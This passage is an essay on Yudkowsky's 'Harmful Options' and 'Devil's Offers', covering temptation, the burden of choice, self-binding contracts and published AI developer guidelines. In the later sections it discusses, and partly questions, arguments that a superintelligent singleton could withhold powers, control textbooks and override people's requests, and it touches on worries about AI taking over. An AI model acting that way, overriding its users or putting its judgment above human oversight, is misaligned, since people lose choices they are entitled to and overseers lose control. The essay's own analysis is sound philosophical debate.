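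Performance on the task is more direct evidence that the temptation did some harm. About 52% of people without access to the story answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those with a free choice. The gap was still 19 percentage points after Toussaert adjusted for differences in what people had wanted, but it was only marginally significant, and she warns that her sample was too small to measure such effects well.

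### The corridor past every enemy

Yudkowsky imagines a computer game in which every level has a side corridor that leads past all the enemies to the goal, and the player who takes it collects everything she could have won by fighting. The corridor is always visible out of the corner of her eye. He thinks the game would be less fun even for a player who refused to use it, because she would know with every alien she shot that there was an easier way.

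The idea comes from *High Challenge*, an essay he had published six days earlier. There he argues that making things easier would eventually lead to a screen that displays "YOU WIN" forever, and that people also value the process of reaching a goal. This explains why the player should refuse the corridor, but not why the corridor would still bother her after she refused it.

Temptation may be one reason an option can harm someone who refuses it. A commenter on *Harmful Options* plays Skyrim, a fantasy game that lets players change the difficulty at any time. The commenter finds the harder settings more satisfying, but feels tempted to switch to an easier one after every tough battle or lost companion. A player who never felt tempted would lose nothing by having the easier settings available.

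Another commenter's example is harder to explain by temptation. In Deus Ex: Human Revolution, ventilation shafts lead around almost every obstacle. Players can ignore them, but the commenter says they undermine an otherwise well-designed game. The problem seems to be that the shafts remove the hero's reason to fight. He would otherwise have to fight a guard to get into the building, but when he could use a shaft instead, only the player still has a reason to fight.

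This may be why Yudkowsky puts the corridor inside the game. Anyone playing can avoid the aliens by switching off the computer and reading about the ending, but the hero cannot, so the hero still has reasons to fight. Skyrim's difficulty setting is also outside the story. The corridor, however, is part of the hero's world, so a hero who walks past it to fight the aliens seems foolish.

Many activities are still worthwhile when there is a visible shortcut, though. People still walk up Snowdon, in Wales, although a railway has run almost to the summit since 1896, and some are probably prouder for having ignored it. They came for the walk, whereas the hero fights only because he needs to get past the enemy. If this is the right distinction, a shortcut does the most harm to people who do something difficult because it needs doing.

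One commenter on *High Challenge* imagines a man who waits tables in a café because he is happy serving people, although machines could do the job. The machines' availability may harm him a lot if he enjoyed being needed, but not if he enjoys the serving itself.

The evidence from games is mostly anecdotal. The game researcher Jesper Juul, quoted in the blog post *Fear of Failing* (2008), noticed a contradiction between the common belief that players want to win and the common belief that they want games to be neither too easy nor too hard. When he tested one of his own small games, players who failed a few times before finishing it rated it more highly than players who never failed. This suggests that people dislike easy wins, but it is only weak evidence about easy wins they have turned down. A better test would be to recruit players who say in advance that they would never use such a corridor,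 show it to half of them, and ask everyone afterwards how much they enjoyed the game.

### Having to give a reason for staying

When other people know that someone has an option, they can ask why she hasn't taken it. In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman argues that this could make a right to euthanasia harmful to patients who want to go on living. Normally nobody asks a sick woman why she is still alive, and her family treats her existence as a fact they all have to cope with. Once she is entitled to ask a doctor to end her life, staying alive becomes her choice. The relatives who care for her may start to wonder why she makes it, and she may not have an answer that satisfies them.

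Velleman does not assume that she would then choose badly, because death might really become the better of her two options if living with their reproach is miserable enough. She would still have been better off without the choice. He draws on Gerald Dworkin's essay *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), which argues that once people can choose, others can hold them responsible for not choosing.

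A commenter on *Harmful Options* mentions a milder case. Some couples who would like a prenuptial agreement would prefer it to be mandatory, because suggesting one may anger the other person. When the agreement is optional, a partner reveals something by asking for one.

Divorce suggests that this burden is not inevitable. Married people in most countries are free to leave, but they are rarely asked why they stay unless the marriage is visibly wretched. If a right to die worked the same way, the questions would go mainly to patients whose lives look bad from the outside, and they are the people Velleman is worried about.

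But patients in many countries can already refuse life-sustaining treatment, so some of them face such questions now. A right to die would extend that burden to others. Keeping the option from everyone would protect them, but it would harm those who would use it to escape suffering they cannot bear. Velleman has identified a real harm in offering the choice, but we cannot tell from his argument which group has more at stake.

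### Being made to choose

Responsibility is hardest to bear when every option is terrible. Yudkowsky mentions the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a very fat man onto the track to stop it. He also refers to William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a camp doctor at Auschwitz makes a mother choose which of her two children will be killed, and both will die if she refuses. His point is that anyone forced to choose between two unacceptable evils suffers whichever they choose.

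Gul and Pesendorfer's model excludes this kind of harm because they assume that having a choice between two options is never worse than being given the worse one. But suppose two outcomes would be worth −90 and −100 to a parent if they simply happened, and being responsible for either would subtract another 15. A parent who chooses the better outcome ends up with −105, which is worse than if either outcome had simply happened.

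In Toussaert's experiment, a person of this kind would have ranked the free choice last. Only eight of the 120 participants ranked it last and preferred no access to guaranteed access, about as many as random ranking would produce. But the stakes were small, since participants only had to decide whether to give up $2 for some gossip.

For *Tragic Choices* (2009), Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar interviewed French and American parents whose newborns had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors normally made it unless the parents objected. The American parents were more troubled by guilt and thoughts of how things might have gone differently. The French parents were more likely to see the death as unavoidable.

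France and the United States differ in many other ways, and interviews alone cannot show that the choice caused the extra distress, so Botti and her colleagues also ran experiments with imagined medical cases. People who imagined making the decision felt worse than people who imagined a doctor making the same one. This supports Yudkowsky, at least for imagined decisions. But people still did not want to give up the decision.

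Offering to let the doctor decide would not fully solve the problem either, because a parent who accepts has still chosen to leave the decision to someone else. The chooser's distress also does not prove that the choice should not exist, since a bystander who cannot stop the trolley is spared a dreadful decision, but the five people on the track still die.

### The Devil who never grants a wish

Yudkowsky imagines a story in which a Devil follows someone around and makes him miserable just by offering him things he never accepts. A commenter on *Harmful Options* reports feeling this sort of misery when watching *Ah! My Goddess*, whose hero keeps failing to take opportunities that the commenter certainly would. This suggests that the Devil story could be painful to watch even if its hero were content.

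A Devil who relied on temptation would find it hard to ruin a life. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, only the most tempting option on the menu matters, so a hundred offers made at once do no more harm than the most tempting one would alone. They acknowledge that temptations might add up in reality, but leave this out to keep the model simple. The Devil would do more harm by coming back every day. He might also do more harm with one huge temptation than with several small ones spread over a week, if Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, are right to allow for each further bit of resistance being harder than the last. But the offers that hurt most are the ones his victim is closest to accepting, and if he wears her down until she accepts, the harm no longer comes from an offer she refused.

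He could do more damage by changing what her work means to her. Suppose she has spent years looking for a cure for a childhood disease, and he offers to supply one tonight on a condition she is sure she should not accept. She feels no temptation and refuses at once. The next morning she goes back to the laboratory knowing that every child who dies of the disease from now on might have lived if she had said yes. Even if she reasons perfectly, she could be worse off, because before his offer she had no way to save those children.

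Yudkowsky says the Devil needs only the ability to grant wishes. But the Devil never grants one, so he needs only to make her believe that he can.

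## Choices people would get wrong, and what a benevolent AI should offer

Yudkowsky's Devil harms people even if they never accept his offers. *Harmful Options* ends by considering people who do accept. Psychologists have documented many mistakes that people make repeatedly, and people also act against their better judgment out of weakness of will. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that sees human reasoning as a flawed algorithm and so knows how someone will choose, where a human adviser could only guess. He asks whether it is kind for such an agent to offer a choice that the person is sure to get wrong.

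Yudkowsky isn't suggesting that governments should generally ban temptations. He also thinks that taking away all of someone's choices would not help her, since it would reduce her life to Progress Quest, a parody computer game that plays itself.

If an agent knows that a man will drink poison, putting it in front of him is a roundabout way of poisoning him. Whether to offer a choice is harder to decide when the agent makes the same offer to many people and only some of them would choose badly. A perfect predictor could make the offer only to those who would choose well, but then none of them could choose badly, and anyone who received an offer could safely follow her first impulse. A reader of the sequel, "Devil's Offers", saw this problem and wrote that a friendly AI could simply disallow every bad choice, except that this would destroy the feeling of free will.

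### The power to rewrite one's own mind

"Devil's Offers" takes its example from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. In Wright's far-future society, the Golden Oecumene, superintelligent machines called Sophotechs will edit anyone's mind on request. On the day Phaethon comes of age, his father Helion warns him that he will be tempted to cut out his human weaknesses by mental surgery, or to indulge them. An adult can destroy his own memory or judgment in one rash moment, and nobody may then cure him against his will, because the law allows all peaceful activity. Phaethon replies that he can't be free to make his own successes without also being free to make his own mistakes.

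Yudkowsky also wants people to own their mistakes. But he thinks the Golden Oecumene is dangerous even for a human who would always choose correctly, because she might not want to have to be so strong at every moment. He recalls that reading the novel led him to the general principle that offering people powers beyond their own does not always help them.

Small risks add up quickly over a long life, as a calculation not in Yudkowsky's essay shows. If someone has the same chance p of yielding to a temptation each day, her chance of yielding at least once in n days is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

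| Daily chance of yielding | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 31% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.4% | 4% |

These figures assume that everyone runs the same risk and that it never changes. If one person in a hundred had a daily chance of 1 in 1,000 and everyone else had none, the average would still be 1 in 100,000, but only 1% of people would ever give in. The real share is probably somewhere in between, since people differ in self-control but most could give in on a bad enough day.

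### Making the power hard to reach

Yudkowsky would prefer a world in which nobody could ask a machine to edit their brain or buy the edit in a shop. People would have to study neuroscience until they could do it themselves. He hopes that anyone smart enough to do it unaided would also be smart enough to decide against it. People would get less help with more destructive powers. For the most destructive powers, they would have to do the science as well as the engineering themselves, and a singleton (a single agent in charge of the whole world) might be justified in banning standard textbooks in certain fields.

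He admits that he is drifting into plots for science fiction. But he kept the principle in *31 Laws of Fun*, his January 2009 summary of the series for people who want to imagine a better world. In law 17, he condenses "Harmful Options" and adds that extra options are especially doubtful when they let people do things they could not have done for themselves. In law 18, he warns against constantly offering people huge and dangerous temptations, such as a completely realistic virtual world, because they would have to resist them every time. In law 19, he says that once people are strong enough to do themselves serious harm without help, stopping them may be too much interference. If so, he concludes, dangerous options need "correspondingly difficult locks".

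Yudkowsky is therefore reluctant to forbid people to use a power they have grown into, since that means protecting them from themselves. Giving people a dangerous power they haven't earned, however, is what he calls a "Devil's offer". Letting people sell such powers to each other, or banning the sale, falls somewhere in between.

Several readers doubted that the lock would keep out the right people. One said that being able to recreate a power from scratch is not a particularly strong sign that someone will use it well. Another pointed out that changing a brain is easier than knowing how to fix it if the change goes wrong. A third said that without textbooks, people would have to study the most dangerous subjects by trial and error, unable to learn from others' mistakes. Yudkowsky called this fair and explained that he was used to artificial intelligence, where beginners fail without hurting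 anyone. He proposed a harder lock that would require someone to build an AI alone on a 100 MHz computer.

But that is still a test of ability. It might well exclude people who don't understand what they are doing, but not people who understand and do it anyway. Doctors know better than most people what opioids do, and some still become addicted.

The lock does provide time, because nobody learns neuroscience in one rash moment. A waiting period would provide time with much less effort, and one reader suggested requiring people to hold to a decision for ten continuous hours. Suppose the Sophotechs acted only on requests repeated two days in a row. If a person's lapses were independent, with a daily chance of 1 in 100,000, her risk over 1,000 years would fall from 97% to about 1 in 27,000. But if each lapse had an even chance of lasting into the next day, the risk would still be about 84%.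 A short delay protects people from impulses but does little for someone in despair for a month.

A policy that at first merely withholds the power to rewrite minds also ends up requiring someone to control what people may teach. Once one person has worked out how to rewrite a mind, she can teach everyone else unless somebody stops her. This is why Yudkowsky contemplates a ban on textbooks.

### Binding oneself in advance

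James Miller, a reader of "Devil's Offers", pointed out that Wright's characters can get some protection by signing a "Werewolf Contract", which appoints someone to keep them away from addictions and harmful mental alterations, by force if necessary. Another reader added that a single decision could protect a person against all her future weak moments.

Yudkowsky asked in reply what gives a person's past self the right to coerce her future self. He asked whether a Christian could sign a contract that lets the Church convert him back if he loses his faith. If society refuses to enforce some of these contracts, it must already have a view about which states of mind are bad, and someone will ask why it doesn't outlaw those states directly. Phaethon is too proud to sign. Yudkowsky thought that many people are at least that foolish, and that it would be cruel to punish them so horribly for it.

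Miller answered that his rationality varies, so at some point it will almost certainly be lower than it is today. He therefore knows better now than he will then. Since nobody can list every bad state of mind in advance, he would rather appoint a guardian who can assess the situation when it arises.

Miller seems right about temporary lapses, and Yudkowsky about lasting changes of conviction. A contract could respect both by letting the guardian delay a change but not prevent it permanently. The Christian who lost his faith would be free after, say, a year, and by then someone who had only had a terrible week would probably have recovered. This wouldn't help the proud man who won't sign. Society could enrol everyone and let people cancel after the same delay, but then it would be deciding for them at the start, a mild form of the paternalism that Miller's contracts were supposed to make unnecessary.

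### Who may withhold

Yudkowsky writes that when he was young, he used to believe a well-meaning superintelligence should offer people plenty of choices and do what they ask. He now thinks he believed this because it was easy to sell. People find the future less frightening when they imagine they will control it, just as an acquaintance of his who drives across the country feels safer driving than flying. Yudkowsky was less afraid of a paternalistic superintelligence than of what others would say if he defended the idea, so he managed not to believe in it.

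This explains why he held the old view but doesn't show that it was wrong. His argument against it is that people choose badly and also misjudge how badly they choose. If so, a superintelligence that cares about them may be a better judge than they are of who should decide.

The first commenter on *Harmful Options*, apparently Robin Hanson (Yudkowsky addresses his reply to "Robin"), asked whom people would trust to remove their choices, and whether anyone could be justified in doing so without that trust. Yudkowsky replied that the problem would be simple if people could always be trusted to say when they could be trusted, but that they can be wrong about this too, as can everyone in the conversation.

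Yudkowsky added that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. Parents are an exception because they know far more than their children, have evolved to care about them, and can draw on long human experience of how such arrangements work out. He said that this was not a metaphor and that matters are different for superhuman minds. If we make the comparison anyway, it isn't very reassuring. A superintelligence would know more than we do, and its makers might succeed in making it care about us, but nobody has any experience of living under one.

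Another commenter, Phil Goetz, found it "deeply creepy and disturbing" to hear this from someone who thought he knew what was good for people and planned to build an AI that would take over the world. Yudkowsky declined to answer, saying that Goetz persistently misrepresented him. Goetz conceded that "take over the world" might have the wrong connotations, but insisted that Yudkowsky intended his AI to be in charge.

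The closest thing to an answer came under "Devil's Offers", where Hanson asked why anyone should work out what a friendly AI would choose if the answer to every objection was that the AI is smarter and more moral than the objector. Yudkowsky replied that he was giving his own guesses about a good future partly to counter the idea that he wanted to create "a God to rule us all". But Goetz's worry is about who would get to act on the argument. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't address that, and neither does the fact that an argument is no worse for coming from someone with large ambitions.

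### When nobody knows that the AI is benevolent

Yudkowsky asks whether it is wise to second-guess a superintelligence that is kind enough to care about people at all. His case for deferring depends on that kindness, and he grants that we should not trust every agent that claims to be trustworthy. He doesn't explain how people would find out whether a superintelligence was kind.

People could not tell from an AI's refusals whether it was benevolent. A superintelligence that wanted to keep people weak would also deny them the power to rewrite their minds, and could give the same reason as a benevolent one. If both would refuse nine times in ten, a refusal is no evidence either way.

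Distinguishing between withholding a power and forbidding it doesn't help much when only one agent can supply it. The owner of the only well in a desert can keep people from drinking without forbidding it. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody calls gravity a tyrant for not offering to float people off into space, and that anyone who works and studies hard enough can build a spaceship. But nobody decides what gravity does, whereas an agent that could grant a power and doesn't has made a decision, and people can reasonably ask it why. Gravity also can't keep people from learning to build a spaceship, while a singleton that controlled the textbooks as well could.

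His proposal in *Free to Optimize*, another essay in the series, goes some way towards meeting this difficulty, though he makes it for a different reason. He imagines an AI that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it hands her $250. She seems to have made nearly all the money herself. But if the AI would have made up any shortfall it foresaw, her work made no difference to the result. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does:

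| What she earns | Total if the AI makes up the shortfall | Total if it gives her $1,000,000 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI gives her 4,000 times as much as the $250, but it interferes less because every dollar she earns still adds to what she has. The first AI leaves all her options open but removes most of her reason to choose between them.

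Yudkowsky therefore suggests that a superintelligence might help by improving the rules of the world instead of intervening in individual lives. The rules would be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own ends, as they use gravity. He compares them to legal precedent, which lets people plan because they can predict what a judge will do.

One reader doubted that such rules could stay simple, since a rule that tracked what humans care about might need an intelligence to apply it. Yudkowsky replied that human judges also reason in very complicated ways, but other humans can predict them because they think like them. This is a reasonable defence of rules that humans apply, but a weaker defence of a rule that dangerous powers must be hard to reach, if a superintelligence decides what counts as dangerous.

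Even so, people could inspect a public rule that covered everyone, argue about it and notice when it changed. If a superintelligence quietly decided which options to offer each person, nobody would know which options it had withheld from them.

### What AI developers propose now

In 2025 and 2026, some researchers took nearly the opposite approach and trained AI assistants to expand the set of outcomes a person can reach. This treats options as good in themselves. It leads to the same conclusion as Yudkowsky's about the $250, because an AI that makes up every shortfall leaves her with one possible total instead of many.

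The two approaches differ on mind-editing. If someone can already reach 1,000 outcomes and an assistant gives her a button that would destroy her judgment, she can now reach 1,001. Simply counting outcomes builds in the dominance argument, because an added option can never lower the score. An assistant that looked further ahead might object that she could reach very little after pressing the button. But it would then have to estimate how likely she was to press it, which again requires predicting her mistakes.

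*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, including care for people's long-term wellbeing without paternalism. If someone decides to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is hers. Yudkowsky would probably accept this for rock climbing but be less willing to help with something that could permanently ruin a mind, although the constitution also counts irreversible harm as a reason for caution.

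Anthropic's guidelines come closest to Yudkowsky's view when they hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what it is asked to do. This resembles his objection to giving people powers too early, as a gift, though he would withhold some powers even from people who ask for them.

Claude also lacks the foresight of Yudkowsky's imagined agent, so Askell and colleagues suggest that it picture 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most senders are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should probably say what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

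The sharpest difference is over trust. Yudkowsky asks whether humans are in any position to second-guess a benevolent superintelligence. Imperfect training could give a model harmful values, and nobody can yet be sure that a model is benevolent, so Askell and colleagues want Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. Preserving oversight fits Yudkowsky's warning about agents that merely claim to be trustworthy, and it adds a safeguard that "Devil's Offers" lacks.

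OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is even warier of letting a model judge what is good for people. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's published framework for how its models should behave. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. They should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in the framework's order of priority. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality very broadly.

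A user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should therefore get the plan, not a lecture on whether the company is ethical. Tobacco is a dangerous temptation that people sell to each other, which Yudkowsky treats as an intermediate case. OpenAI also denies that intelligence alone can settle how to trade one value against another. That counts against deferring to a superintelligence just because it is smarter, though Yudkowsky also requires its motives to overlap strongly with ours.

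OpenAI combines a small set of hard rules, which users cannot change, with a larger set of defaults, which they can. A default can leave an option available without presenting it to anyone. This may handle tempting options better than either offering or forbidding them, because someone who never thinks to ask has no visible shortcut to resist. It disadvantages people who would have wanted the option but never learn that they could have asked for it.
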